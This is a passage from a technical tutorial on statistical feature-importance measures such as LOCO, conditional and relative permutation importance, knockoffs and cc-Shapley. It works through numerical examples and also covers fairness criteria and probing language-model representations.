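The choice depends partly on which relationships are easier to model. Redrawing suits problems where the features have a simple or well-understood joint distribution, or where the analyst has many rows without a recorded target. For a continuous feature, one simple method is to predict X_j from the other features by regression and add the residual from a randomly chosen row. This works if the residuals have the same distribution whatever values the other features take. Refitting avoids modelling X_j, but Reyero Lobo and colleagues note that it usually takes more computation, because models of the target tend to be more complex than models of one feature.

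Refitting also adds noise, since two separately trained models can differ for reasons unrelated to X_j. On the bike rental data, Reyero Lobo and colleagues found that LOCO, CFI and the surplus gave similar rankings, but that LOCO estimates varied more from run to run.

### Why they agree under squared loss

Write m(X) = E[Y | X] for the optimal model and m_-j(X_-j) = E[Y | X_-j] for the optimal model without X_j. Splitting the squared loss as before gives, for any prediction g that depends only on the features and the redrawn values,

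E[(Y − g)²] − E[(Y − m(X))²] = E[(m(X) − g)²]

The rest of the proof consists of choosing g.

- For LOCO, g is m_-j(X_-j), which is the mean of m(X) given X_-j. The right-hand side is therefore E[Var(m(X) | X_-j)].
- For the surplus, averaging m over enough draws of X_j also produces m_-j(X_-j). The loss of the constant prediction appears in both value functions and cancels, so the surplus equals LOCO.
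- For CFI, g is m(X̃_j, X_-j). Given X_-j, m(X) and g are independent and have the same distribution, so their mean squared difference is twice their variance.

Therefore

LOCO_j = v(all) − v(all but j) = ½ CFI_j

If the analyst averages predictions over K draws, the result is (1 + 1/K) times LOCO, because the average still varies with the draws. One draw gives CFI, which is twice LOCO, and 100 draws overstate LOCO by 1%.

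Reyero Lobo and colleagues use this identity to dispute a textbook claim that LOCO and CFI are not comparable because only LOCO retrains the model. They are right about the population values, but LOCO and CFI can still differ for imperfect models.

Their Theorem 4.1 lists seven supposedly equal expressions, but the first, E[Var(Y | X_-j)], does not belong there. By the law of total variance,

E[Var(Y | X_-j)] = E[Var(m(X) | X_-j)] + E[Var(Y | X)]

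and the last term is the noise variance. The first expression therefore matches the others only when there is no noise, and the proof in their appendix does not cover it. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, give the correct form, with m(X) in place of Y.

In the two-feature linear model, LOCO for X_1 is b_1²(1 − r²), the gain from adding X_1 to X_2. The last row of the table assumes a noise variance of 1.

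| Quantity for X_1 | Proxy | Suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| LOCO, or surplus | 0 | 0.2304 |
| CFI | 0 | 0.4608 |
| E[Var(Y given X_2)] | 1 | 1.2304 |

An analyst who used the last quantity would give the proxy a score of 1, although it adds nothing to X_2.

The factor of two is specific to squared loss. In the noisy XOR, where Y flips one time in ten, LOCO is 0.16 and CFI is 0.32 under squared loss. Under cross-entropy, LOCO is 0.531 bits and CFI is 1.27 bits, because redrawing X_1 makes the model assign probability 0.9 to the wrong value of Y in half the rows. Without the flips, LOCO is 1 bit and CFI is infinite under cross-entropy.

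### Zero means replaceable

A feature can score zero and still be associated with the target. Overlooking this is the most common way to misread these scores. For example, two exact copies of a decisive marker both score zero, because a model refitted without one copy predicts just as well from the other, and redrawing either column given the other reproduces the original values.

Scores also shrink when features only partly overlap. Let Y be standard normal, and let each of k features be Y plus independent noise of variance 1. The best prediction from all k features has a mean squared error of 1/(k + 1), so the LOCO score for each feature is 1/k − 1/(k + 1).

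| Readings in the table | Gain from one alone | LOCO for each | Gain from all together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.909 |

With ten readings, the LOCO scores add up to only 0.09, a tenth of what the readings contribute together. In XOR, each feature scores one bit, so the scores add up to two bits, but the pair carries only one. Verdinelli and Wasserman also define LOCO for a set of features by comparing the full model with one that lacks the whole set. For the ten readings, that score is 0.909.

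A LOCO of zero therefore supports dropping one feature while keeping the rest. After dropping it, the analyst has to recompute the other scores, because a feature that was replaceable before may now be essential. (Raskutti and colleagues define LOCO's target relative to a loss and a class of models, so a zero can also come from either of those.)

### Whether correlation distorts the score

Verdinelli and Wasserman object to this shrinkage and call it *correlation distortion*. In a linear model, LOCO is the squared coefficient β_j² times the variance of X_j that the other features don't explain. Verdinelli and Wasserman regard β_j² as the feature's intrinsic importance, and worry that users will take a low score to mean that the prediction hardly depends on X_j.

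In the earlier simulation with Y = 2X_1 + X_3 + noise, X_1 has a correlation of 0.8 with an unused feature, so its LOCO is 4 × 0.36 = 1.44, while X_3 scores 1. If the correlation were 0.9, X_1 would score 0.76 and fall below X_3, even though the equation would be the same.

Their remedy is to divide by the unexplained variance:

rescaled LOCO_j = LOCO_j / E[(X_j − E[X_j | X_-j])²]

In a linear model this equals β_j², so X_1 scores 4 and X_3 scores 1 at any correlation below 1. The suppressor scores 0.36 and the proxy still scores 0. Rescaling changes the size of the scores but not which features score zero.

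Unlike the original LOCO, the rescaled score depends on the units of X_j. Recording a marker in milligrams instead of grams divides its score by a million. The rescaled score is also unstable when correlations are high. At a correlation of 0.99, the divisor is about 0.02, so an error of 0.01 in LOCO becomes an error of 0.5 in the rescaled score.

For nonlinear models, rescaling doesn't remove the effect of correlation either, as Verdinelli and Wasserman acknowledge. If Y = X_1² and X_1 and X_2 are jointly normal with variance 1 and correlation r, LOCO for X_1 is 2(1 − r⁴) and the rescaled score is 2(1 + r²). As r increases from 0 towards 1, LOCO falls from 2 towards 0, while the rescaled score rises from 2 towards 4.

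Verdinelli and Wasserman also consider a stronger correction, the value LOCO would take if X_j were independent of the other features. Estimating this value, like computing PFI, requires predictions for combinations of feature values that rarely occur, and simple estimates of it are more biased. They call correcting for correlation a "Faustian bargain" and recommend the rescaled LOCO as the simplest and most reliable compromise.

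No correction helps with exact copies, for which the rescaled score is 0/0. Two of Verdinelli and Wasserman's own examples show why. Both have d identical features. In one, Y = βX_1 + noise, and they say that a score of zero misleads us into thinking X_1 is unimportant. In the other, Y is γ times the sum of the remaining features, plus noise, and they object that X_1 gets a large Shapley value despite having no role in the equation. But if β = (d − 1)γ, the two examples have the same joint distribution. No score that depends only on this distribution can call X_1 important in one and unimportant in the other. (The Shapley value in the second example should also be γ²(d − 1)²/d, not the γ²d² that they print.)

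The argument for leaving the shrinkage in is that the score then correctly measures what the analyst would lose without X_j. In the earlier example with b_1 = 1 and r = 0.99, that loss was only about 0.02. A doctor deciding whether to pay for the test needs that number rather than the rescaled score of 1. Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that whether the shrinkage counts as a distortion depends on the objective, and Verdinelli and Wasserman agree that a LOCO of zero for a perfectly correlated feature is technically correct. The original score is better for deciding which features are worth measuring. The rescaled score is more like a squared regression coefficient, so it suits someone who wants to know how steeply the prediction changes with X_j when the other features stay fixed.

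### Why no test works for every distribution

An estimated LOCO or CFI is almost never exactly zero, so the analyst needs a test to decide whether a small score is noise. A valid test at the 5% level rejects a true null at most 5% of the time. Its *power* is the probability that it rejects a false null.

Comparing the real data with shuffled copies, as for mutual information, always gives a valid test of unconditional association. A similar approach works for testing association given a feature with only a few values, because the analyst can test within each group of rows that share a value and combine the results.

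With a continuous conditioning variable, usually no two rows share a value. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that this makes testing conditional independence impossible in general. Suppose a test rejects at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which X and Y are independent given Z. Then, at any sample size, it also rejects at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which they are dependent. The test is therefore no better at detecting dependence than rejecting at random 5% of the time.

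We can see why informally by imagining that we change the digits of Z from the tenth decimal place onwards to encode the value of X. The table looks almost the same, but Z now determines X to high precision, so X adds essentially no information about the target beyond what Z provides. A test that is valid for all distributions has to allow for every such encoding, so it cannot reliably reject the null hypothesis.

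Useful tests must therefore assume something about the data. In Shah and Peters's test, the *generalised covariance measure* (GCM), the analyst regresses X_j and Y separately on the other features, multiplies the two residuals in each row, and tests whether the average product is zero. The GCM has the right false-positive rate in large samples if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of rows. This holds, for example, if each mean squared error shrinks slightly faster than 1/√n, which many flexible regression methods can achieve. In simulations, Shah and Peters found the GCM competitive with the best existing tests.

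Testing the residuals for any dependence, rather than just covariance, would be a mistake. Shah and Peters give the example X = Z·N_1 and Y = Z·N_2, where Z, N_1 and N_2 are independent standard normal variables. X and Y are independent given Z, but their residuals both tend to be large in magnitude when |Z| is large, so a test for general dependence would wrongly reject the null hypothesis of conditional independence.

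Because the GCM uses covariance, it misses some associations. For the suppressor, the average product is b_1(1 − r²) = −0.384, which the test can detect. But in XOR, X_1 and Y have a covariance of 1/4 when X_2 = 0 and −1/4 when X_2 = 1. The average is zero, so the GCM has no power to detect X_1.

### Why an ordinary t-test fails for LOCO

One way to test LOCO is to subtract the full model's loss from the reduced model's loss in each row of new data and apply a t-test to the differences. A t-test compares the average difference with its standard error. Under the null, the two optimal models are identical, so the differences shrink towards zero in every row as the fitted models improve. The test can then be unreliable, because the bias in the average difference can stay as large as the standard error. The small size of the differences is not itself a problem, since dividing them all by the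 same number leaves the t statistic unchanged.

For example, let X_j be a standard normal feature unrelated to everything else. Suppose the reduced model is optimal, and the full model differs from it only by a small coefficient c on X_j. If the noise ε has variance 1, the difference in loss for one row is

ε² − (ε − cX_j)² = 2cX_jε − c²X_j²

This has mean −c² and a standard deviation of about 2|c|. With n rows for testing, the t statistic is centred on −√n|c|/2 instead of 0. An analyst who estimates c from n other rows typically gets a value of about 1/√n in size, so the statistic is shifted by about −0.4 on average, however large n is. This shift makes the test reject too rarely, but the test can reject too often if the reduced model fits worse than the full one for some unrelated reason.

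One remedy is to use separate parts of the data for the full and reduced models, which keeps the variance of the comparison from vanishing. Another is to add a term of order 1/√n to the standard error. Both reduce power. In *Semi-knockoffs*, Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial (2026) compared these remedies with other tests on simulated tables of 300 rows and 50 features. Despite its lower power, the test with separate data rejected true nulls too often, because its error rate is guaranteed only in large samples. The test with the larger standard error was so conservative that it detected no important features in a breast cancer data set.

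### What double robustness buys

CFI, unlike LOCO, is *doubly robust*. If X_j is independent of Y given the other features (a null feature), its CFI is zero when either X_j is redrawn correctly or the fitted model does not use it. Correct redrawing leaves the joint distribution of features and target unchanged, so no model's expected loss on new data changes, however badly the model fits. If the model does not use X_j, its loss stays the same even when the redrawn values are wrong.

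Suppose X_2 is standard normal, Y = X_2², and X_1 is Y plus independent noise of variance 2. X_1 gives no information about Y beyond what X_2 gives, but a linear model cannot use X_2 to predict its square. The best linear model has a squared loss of 1 with X_1 and 2 without it, so LOCO for linear models is 1. CFI for the linear model with both features is 0, because an X_1 redrawn given X_2 is again X_2² plus noise and predicts Y just as well as the original.

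When the model and the redrawing are both only approximately right, their errors multiply. *Semi-knockoffs* proves that, for a null feature and a smooth model, errors in redrawing change the loss by an amount of order a × b, where a is the model's sensitivity to X_j and b is the error in the redrawn values. If both are about 0.01, the change is about 0.0001. Double robustness protects against false positives but not false negatives, because a model that fails to use an important feature gives it a CFI of zero.

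### Tests based on redrawn features

If the analyst knows the exact distribution of X_j given the other features, the impossibility theorem no longer applies. The analyst can redraw X_j from that distribution 99 times, compute any measure of association for the original table and each redrawn one, and rank the 100 values. Under the null, the original's value is equally likely to have any rank, so the false positive rate is exact at any sample size. In practice, the analyst usually has to estimate the distribution.

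In *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests*, Blesch, Koenen and colleagues (2025) redraw a feature X_j given the others, using a forest trained to tell real rows from synthetic ones. The first synthetic rows come from shuffling each column separately. Later ones are drawn from the forest's own leaves, and training repeats until the forest can do no better than guess. By then the features should be roughly independent within each leaf. To redraw X_j for a row, the method picks a leaf that fits the row's other features and draws a value of X_j from it. The same forest works for every feature, including categorical ones.

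They apply a t-test to the resulting CFI. Reyero Lobo and colleagues consider this test invalid because the variance vanishes under the null, but that objection is weaker here than for LOCO. If the values are redrawn from the exact distribution and the test data are new, swapping the original and redrawn values only flips the sign of the difference in loss, so the differences are symmetric around zero. Errors in the estimated distribution break this symmetry, and Blesch and colleagues' theory assumes there are none.

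The test did well in their simulations, which used 10,000 tables of 1,000 rows, with ten features and a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring features. When the tested feature had no effect, the test rejected the null hypothesis about 5% of the time. As the effect grew, power reached 100% for neural networks, support vector machines and random forests. Power also reached 100% for linear models, except when the target depended on whether a feature was near the middle of its range, because that relationship has no linear trend.

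When the forest's leaves were small, the redrawn values stayed close to the originals, which lowered both the error rate and the power. When the leaves were large, the forest missed some of the correlation between features, and the error rate rose slightly above 5%. The simulations are therefore reassuring for moderate correlations, but they don't show what happens at 0.9 or above.

*Knockoffs*, which Barber and Candès introduced in 2015, test all the features together and control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of null features among those selected. A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a feature, made without using Y. Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged. This requirement is stricter than the one for redrawing one feature at a time.

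The analyst fits a model to the features and knockoffs together, and computes a score W_j that is positive when X_j appears more important than its knockoff. In a lasso, a linear regression that sets small coefficients to zero, W_j can be the difference between the two coefficients' absolute values. For a null feature, W_j is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of large negative scores indicates how many large positive ones are false. To control the rate at q, the analyst selects all features with W_j ≥ t, where t is the smallest threshold for which

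(1 + number of scores ≤ −t) / (number of scores ≥ t) ≤ q

If 12 scores are above t and one is below −t, the ratio is (1 + 1)/12, or about 0.17, which is below q = 0.2. The guarantee holds at any sample size if the knockoffs are exact. But the ratio is at least 1 divided by the number of selected features, so with q = 0.1 the procedure selects at least ten features or none. If a doctor has only ten markers to test, it will select all of them or none.

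*Semi-knockoffs* redraws X_j twice, once given the other features and once given the other features and Y, instead of constructing full knockoffs. Under the null, Y adds no information about X_j given the other features, so the two values have the same distribution and either is equally likely to give the model a higher loss. If X_j is associated with Y given the other features, the value redrawn with Y is usually closer to the original and tends to give a lower loss. The analyst can test each feature with a rank test on the paired losses, or use the average difference in loss as W_j in the knockoff procedure. Neither use requires holding back data for testing, which other tests for arbitrary models usually need.

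The finite-sample guarantees assume that the analyst knows the exact conditional means of X_j, both with and without conditioning on Y. The paper proves that the two loss distributions approach each other under the null when the analyst estimates these means with regularised linear regressions. It conjectures that the signs also behave as required, and supports this with simulations.

The paper shows error rates and power only in plots. In the tables of 300 rows and 50 features, semi-knockoffs controlled the error rate and usually had more power than a comparable test that holds back data. Holding back data lowered the R² of a gradient boosting model from 0.91 to 0.886. It hardly changed the fit of a neural network, and both tests had full power there. With 400 features and 300 rows, the features' joint distribution was so hard to estimate that ordinary knockoffs exceeded their target false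 discovery rate. Semi-knockoffs stayed within it, possibly because of double robustness.

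## Measuring association given a chosen subset

Most patients will never have all ten tests, so a doctor may need to know what an expensive marker adds to a panel of three cheap ones. Refitting, averaging and redrawing can each be adapted to a chosen set G, but redrawing then requires extra assumptions.

### Three procedures for a set G

To *refit*, the analyst trains one model on the features in G and another on G plus X_j, and compares their losses on new data:

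E[L(Y, f_G(X_G))] − E[L(Y, f_G∪j(X_G, X_j))]

The *surplus* becomes v(G ∪ {j}) − v(G), and the analyst has to average the full model's predictions over every feature outside each set. If G is a panel of three markers out of ten, the analyst draws the other seven markers given those three to compute v(G), then draws the remaining six given four to compute v(G ∪ {j}).

For optimal models, the two procedures give the same value, which is I(X_j; Y | X_G) under cross-entropy. Under squared loss, a value of zero again rules out only an effect on the mean. Refitting gives LOCI if G is empty and LOCO if G contains every other feature. For optimal models, the surplus gives the same two quantities.

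König, Molnar and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Feature Importance*, proposed a third procedure. *Relative feature importance* (RFI) keeps the full model and replaces X_j with a value X̃_j drawn from the distribution of X_j among cases with the same X_G:

RFI_j^G = E[L(Y, f(X̃_j, X_-j))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

Given X_G, the new value must be independent of Y and of the remaining features. When G contains every other feature, RFI equals CFI. When G is empty, RFI equals PFI rather than LOCI, so the dispute over what PFI measures also applies to RFI.

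### Why RFI needs extra assumptions

Suppose we add a panel Z to the two-feature linear model, so that Y = Z + b_1 X_1 + b_2 X_2 + ε, where Z is independent of X_1, X_2 and ε. The doctor asks what X_1 adds to Z.

| Measure for X_1 given Z, squared loss | Proxy | Suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting, or surplus | 0.81 | 0 |
| RFI | 0 | 0.72 |

RFI gives the wrong answer in both cases because the full model still contains X_2. The model does not use the proxy, since X_2 already supplies the proxy's information, so redrawing the proxy changes nothing. The model uses the suppressor to correct X_2, but a doctor who had only Z and the suppressor would gain nothing from the suppressor. Refitting avoids this problem because neither of its two models contains X_2, and the surplus does so by averaging X_2 out.

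X_R denotes the features other than X_j and those in G. König and colleagues prove that a non-zero RFI implies that X_j is associated with Y given X_G, or with X_R given X_G and Y, or both. To conclude that X_j is associated with Y given X_G, Ewald and colleagues therefore require X_j to be independent of X_R given X_G and Y. To conclude from an RFI of zero that X_j is independent of Y given X_G, they also require X_j to be independent of X_R given X_G alone, and the model to be optimal under cross-entropy.

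The assumption behind a non-zero RFI often fails when several features influence the target. If Y = X_1 + X_2 + ε, where X_1 and X_2 are independent, they become dependent once Y is known, because if Y is high and X_1 is low, X_2 is probably high. The assumption is more plausible when a disease raises several markers through separate mechanisms.

Training the model on only G and X_j is a simple way to avoid both independence assumptions. No features then remain outside the set, so RFI is the CFI of this smaller model. Under squared loss with an optimal model, this RFI equals twice the surplus.

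The procedures also differ in how much computation they need. Ewald and colleagues note that the surplus gets easier to compute as G approaches the full set, because there are fewer features to average out, while refitting takes more computation. An analyst who wants to compare many panels must refit for each one. For redrawing, Blesch and colleagues point out that knockoff samplers need refitting whenever the set changes, whereas their generative forest can handle any set once trained. Burk and colleagues considered LOCI rarely useful, but they find the version that leaves in a whole group of features more useful, especially when the analyst uses subject knowledge to pick the group.

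### Choosing the set: a cheaper panel

The choice of G usually matters more than the choice of procedure. If a doctor is deciding whether to order the marker, G should contain what the doctor will know at that point.

As before, the cheap markers are noisy readings of a standard normal Y, each with a noise variance of 1. The expensive marker has a noise variance of 0.25, so one expensive reading is as informative as four cheap ones.

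| Already measured | Squared error without the expensive marker | Squared error with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Three cheap markers | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Nine cheap markers | 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.029 |

The marker's gain for a patient with three results is more than four times the gain given all nine, so an analyst who reported only the gain given all nine would understate it for that patient.

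The question "Can the panel replace the marker?" is also ambiguous. It can mean whether the panel predicts about as well as the marker, or whether the marker's gain given the panel is zero, which is a much stronger condition. The three cheap markers together reduce the error by 0.75, and the expensive marker alone reduces it by 0.8, so a doctor who can afford only one option loses little by choosing the panel. But adding the expensive marker to the panel still halves the remaining error, so the panel does not contain everything the marker could contribute to the prediction.

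### Choosing the set: known confounders

A *confounder* is a common cause of a feature and the target. To find out how much of a feature's importance comes from a confounder, the analyst can put the confounder in G, even if it is not one of the model's inputs.

König and colleagues simulate this with a confounder C that a linear regression did not see in training. X_1 is unrelated to C, X_2 and X_3 are each C plus noise, and Y = X_1 + X_2 + C + noise. The regression gave X_3 a coefficient of 0.67 because X_3 helps it estimate the missing C. Their equations imply these population values:

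| Feature | PFI | RFI given C |
|---|---|---|
| X_1 | 2 | 2 |
| X_2 | 5.44 | 2.33 |
| X_3 | 1.11 | 0 |

X_3 has no association with Y once C is known, so its score falls to zero even though the model still uses it. X_2 keeps part of its score because it also influences Y directly. C is a common cause by construction in this simulation, but with real data the analyst has to know that from a source other than the data.

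### Choosing the set: a protected attribute and its proxies

*Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (König, Freiesleben and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that uses zip code and job experience but not ethnicity. Ethnicity is associated with zip code, so information about ethnicity can still reach the predictions. PFI gives ethnicity a score of zero because the model does not use it. Conditional SAGE detects the association but does not show whether the information enters through zip code or job experience, which an auditor needs to know to change the model. DEDACT splits a feature's importance by the variables that supply its information, or a variable's importance by the features that carry its information into the model.

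RFI can address part of this problem. The auditor redraws zip code first from its overall distribution and then from its distribution given ethnicity, and compares the two RFI scores. König and colleagues prove that if adding a variable to G changes the RFI of X_j, then X_j is associated with that variable given the original G.

They also consider a *resolving variable*, a criterion that may legitimately affect a decision even though it is associated with the protected attribute. In their simulation, which we relabel here, the protected attribute A influences a resolving variable V, and V influences X_3. A also influences X_4 without going through V. The regression predicts Y with X_3 + X_4 almost exactly and uses neither A nor V. The equations give these population values:

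| Redrawn given | RFI of X_3 | RFI of X_4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (PFI) | 4.18 | 4 |
| A | 2.18 | 2 |
| V | 0.18 | 3 |
| V and A | 0.18 | 2 |

Once V is in the set, adding A does not change the score of X_3, because X_3 is related to A only through V. Adding A still lowers the score of X_4 from 3 to 2, so X_4 contains information about A that V does not account for.

But RFI can fall even when the predictions do not depend on A. Suppose X_3 and X_4 are each A plus their own noise, where A and the two noise terms are independent with variance 1, and Y = X_3 − X_4 + ε. Redrawing either feature conditional on A, rather than from its marginal distribution, halves its RFI from 4 to 2. Yet A cancels out of X_3 − X_4, so the optimal model's predictions are independent of A. The auditor should therefore test directly whether the predictions depend on A.

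### Fairness criteria as different nulls

Raskutti and colleagues interpret common fairness criteria as different nulls for the protected attribute. In the following two, the prediction Ŷ takes the place of the target:

- *Demographic parity* requires I(A; Ŷ) = 0, so the predictions must have the same distribution in every group.
- *Equalised odds* requires I(A; Ŷ | Y) = 0, so the predictions must have the same distribution in every group among people with the same true outcome.

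Demographic parity requires no unconditional association between a model's predictions and a protected attribute, while equalised odds requires no association given the true outcome. The true outcome is not another feature, so an auditor can check equalised odds only where outcomes are known. A lender, for example, doesn't usually find out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

Suppose 80% of applicants in one group would repay a loan and 50% in another. A perfect predictor satisfies equalised odds but violates demographic parity, because it approves 80% of the first group and 50% of the second. A lender could achieve parity by approving half of each group, choosing only people who would repay. It would then approve everyone who would repay in the second group but only 62.5% of those who would in the first, which violates equalised odds. Neither criterion implies the other,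 and the same is true of the null hypotheses for features.

*Proxy fairness* uses the protected attribute A as the target and tests whether a feature X_j contains information about A that the other features do not. The null hypothesis is I(X_j; A | X_-j) = 0. An auditor should not use this test to clear features one by one, because if the data included zip code and an exact copy of it, both would satisfy the null hypothesis even if zip code predicted A well.

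### What data alone cannot settle

If the doctor wants to predict a disease, the right set G depends only on what the doctor will know when making the prediction. If the question is about causes, the right set also depends on how the data arose, which we may not be able to determine from the joint distribution.

In the noisy chain X_1 → X_2 → Y, X_2 is a *mediator*, a variable through which X_1 affects Y. X_1 is a real cause of Y, but it adds no information about Y once X_2 is known. If the first arrow is reversed, X_2 becomes a common cause of X_1 and Y, and X_1 has no effect on Y, yet the joint distribution is exactly the same. Conditioning on X_2 removes a real effect in the chain and a spurious association in the common-cause case, and no amount of data on these three variables can distinguish the two cases.

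Conditioning on a common effect can also create an association. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Blood glucose is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

where C is the carbohydrate intake at breakfast, Y is 1 for the 15% of patients with diabetes and 0 for the rest, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. (G is a single feature here.) Breakfast and diabetes are independent. But at a glucose reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is 87% if C is 40 and 1% if C is 80, because a large breakfast accounts for the high reading. An analyst who forgot what the variables meant might conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

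### Intervening on the context

Martin and Haufe propose *cc-Shapley*, short for causal context Shapley, to prevent this misreading. The ordinary Shapley value in their paper averages how much X_j changes the expected target when a set S of other features is known:

E[Y | X_j, S] − E[Y | S]

These are signed changes in the prediction for an individual case, rather than the reductions in loss that SAGE averages. cc-Shapley uses the same weights but replaces each change with

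E[Y | X_j, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

Here do(S) means setting the features in S by intervention, so that their usual causes no longer affect them. If someone set a patient's glucose to 130, the reading would not depend on breakfast or diabetes. Knowing the size of the breakfast would then not change the probability of diabetes, so breakfast gets a cc-Shapley value of zero. Glucose keeps its importance because the method observes the feature being scored instead of setting it.

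To compute a term, the analyst needs a *structural causal model*, which expresses each variable as a function of its direct causes and noise. The analyst draws the features in S from their original joint distribution, removes the influence of their causes, and simulates the other variables. One model then predicts Y from S, another predicts Y from S and X_j, and the difference between their predictions is the contribution of X_j.

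Martin and Haufe tested the idea on 3,000 random linear causal models, each with eight features. They compared the regression coefficient of X_1 alone with its coefficient given X_2 and its coefficient when X_2 is set by intervention. Where X_2 connected X_1 to the target mainly as a common effect, conditioning on X_2 usually changed the coefficient substantially, whereas intervening on X_2 left it about the same. They estimated the causal graphs from the data with an algorithm that requires linear relationships and non-Gaussian noise, both of which the simulation had by construction.

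In a second simulation, body mass index (BMI) raises the risk of diabetes, and both affect two blood sugar measurements. With ordinary Shapley values, a high BMI appears to lower the risk. The cc-Shapley values have the expected sign, and those for BMI equal its contribution when nothing else is known.

The real data are concentrations of eight proteins whose causal graph was established in earlier work, with PKA as the target. Considered alone, a high level of PKC was associated with slightly more PKA. PKC's ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, while its cc-Shapley values stayed slightly positive. We would expect this pattern if common effects had distorted the ordinary values, but the correct importance of PKC is unknown, so the match between its cc-Shapley values and the unconditional association doesn't prove that they did.

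To use the method, the analyst must know the causal graph or be able to estimate it, and there must be no hidden common causes. With ten features, each feature has 512 possible contexts, and each context requires two fitted models. Martin and Haufe do not test faster approximations.

cc-Shapley also doesn't solve the problem of mediators. In the chain X_1 → X_2 → Y, setting X_2 from outside blocks the effect of X_1 just as conditioning on X_2 does. With these two features, the cc-Shapley value of X_1 is therefore only half its unconditional contribution, although its entire effect on Y is real.

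The association that cc-Shapley removes is relevant to some decisions. A doctor who has a glucose reading of 130 should ask about breakfast, because the answer can change the probability of diabetes from 87% to 1%. The doctor needs the association between breakfast and diabetes given glucose, so a score of zero for breakfast would be misleading.

### What a representation adds to a baseline

Researchers ask a similar question about language models' internal states. They train a *probe*, usually a simple classifier, to predict some property from the numbers that a model computes for a word or sentence. A high score may mean little if the property can be predicted from the input alone. For example, a word's identity often determines its part of speech.

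A common remedy is to train one probe on the internal representation X_j and another on a baseline G, such as word identity, then subtract the baseline's score to get v({j}) − v(G). Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that a representation could contain exactly the information that word identity leaves out and still score below the baseline. They instead train one probe on the baseline and another on the baseline plus the representation, and the difference in scores estimates v(G ∪ {j}) − v(G). In the example of two witnesses to a coin toss, subtracting one witness's information from the other's gives zero, but the second report still adds 0.211 bits to the first.

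A representation computed from a sentence can make the sentence's information easier to use but cannot add to it, so Hewitt and colleagues define information relative to a chosen family of probes. In ELMo, an early language model, subtracting the input layer's information about part of speech from each contextual layer's gave 0.20 bits for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing, which measures what a layer adds when the probe also has the input layer, gave 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the apparent decline between the layers was therefore a loss of information that the input layer already provided.

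*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares separate scores for a probe on hidden states and for baselines built from the prompt. It reports that the probe predicted correct answers at most about 3 percentage points better than the strongest baseline, and 2.5 points worse on questions about obscure subjects. These differences do not measure how much the hidden states would add to the baseline. Combining the two could improve prediction even on the obscure subjects, where the probe alone did worse.

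*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) directly measured how much hidden states add to a baseline that combines the prompt, the answer, token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. It measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random wrong answer a higher error score than a random right one. When two models had to recall security identifiers, hidden states raised the AUROC by only 0.0016 and 0.0040. For one of the models, the identifiers alone gave an AUROC of 0.98, so there was little room for improvement.

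On multiple-choice questions, hidden states added 0.0596 for Llama when the baseline's text features covered only the option the model had selected. When Li and colleagues also included the full response, the gain fell to 0.0387. The hidden states were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the choice of G.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, adds an upper limit to the comparison. The *floor* is how well the baseline predicts the target, the *ceiling* is how well the full input predicts it, and the *headroom* is the difference. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, and probed them for a quantity that depends partly on how much the true effects vary between studies. The baseline was the reported sampling variances. On data like those used in training, the representation added 0.58 to the baseline's R², out of a headroom of 0.62. On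 data where sampling noise dominated, it added only 0.31, mainly because the headroom had fallen to 0.33. It still recovered about 95% of the headroom. This share is only as reliable as the estimated ceiling, since underestimating the ceiling inflates the share.

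## Choosing, checking and reporting a measure

Ewald and colleagues cite a study in which practitioners from industry and science chose between explanation methods. Most went by superficial criteria, such as a method's year of publication or whether its output matched their intuition. It is safer to settle the question first and let it determine the score. Reyero Lobo and colleagues recommend three stages: define the population value, estimate it, and provide statistical guarantees. In more detail, the steps are:

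1. Write the question as a null. Name the feature, the target and the conditioning set, as in "the expensive marker is independent of the disease given the three cheap markers". An auditor who wants to know what one particular model does needs a null about that model instead.
2. Pick a score whose population value is zero when the null holds, and preferably only then.
3. Pick a loss that can detect the kind of dependence that matters.
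4. Fit the model, and check on new data that it predicts well enough to stand in for the optimal one.
5. Estimate the score and its uncertainty, allowing for the number of features tested.
6. Report the score with its conditioning set, the loss, and the model's error with and without the feature.

### Which score for which question

The table covers the second step. Most of the conditions come from Ewald and colleagues, and the second PFI row adapts an argument from Reyero Lobo and colleagues. "Optimal" means optimal under squared loss or cross-entropy unless the table names one of them.

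| Is X_j associated with Y … | Score | Non-zero means yes if … | Zero means no if … |
|---|---|---|---|
| on its own? | Mutual information | always | always |
| on its own? | LOCI | the one-feature model is optimal | it is optimal under cross-entropy |
| on its own? | PFI | X_j is independent of the other features given Y | X_j is also independent of them without conditioning, and the model is optimal under cross-entropy |
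| given all other features? | CFI | the redrawing is correct | the model is also optimal under cross-entropy |
| given all other features? | LOCO or surplus | the models are optimal | they are optimal under cross-entropy |
| given all other features? | PFI | the model is optimal and every shuffled combination can occur | the noise is also independent of the features |
| given a chosen set G? | Refitting or surplus | the models are optimal | they are optimal under cross-entropy |
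| given a chosen set G? | RFI | X_j is independent of the remaining features given G and Y | X_j is also independent of them given G alone, and the model is optimal under cross-entropy |
| given at least one set? | Conditional SAGE value | the model is optimal | it is optimal under cross-entropy |

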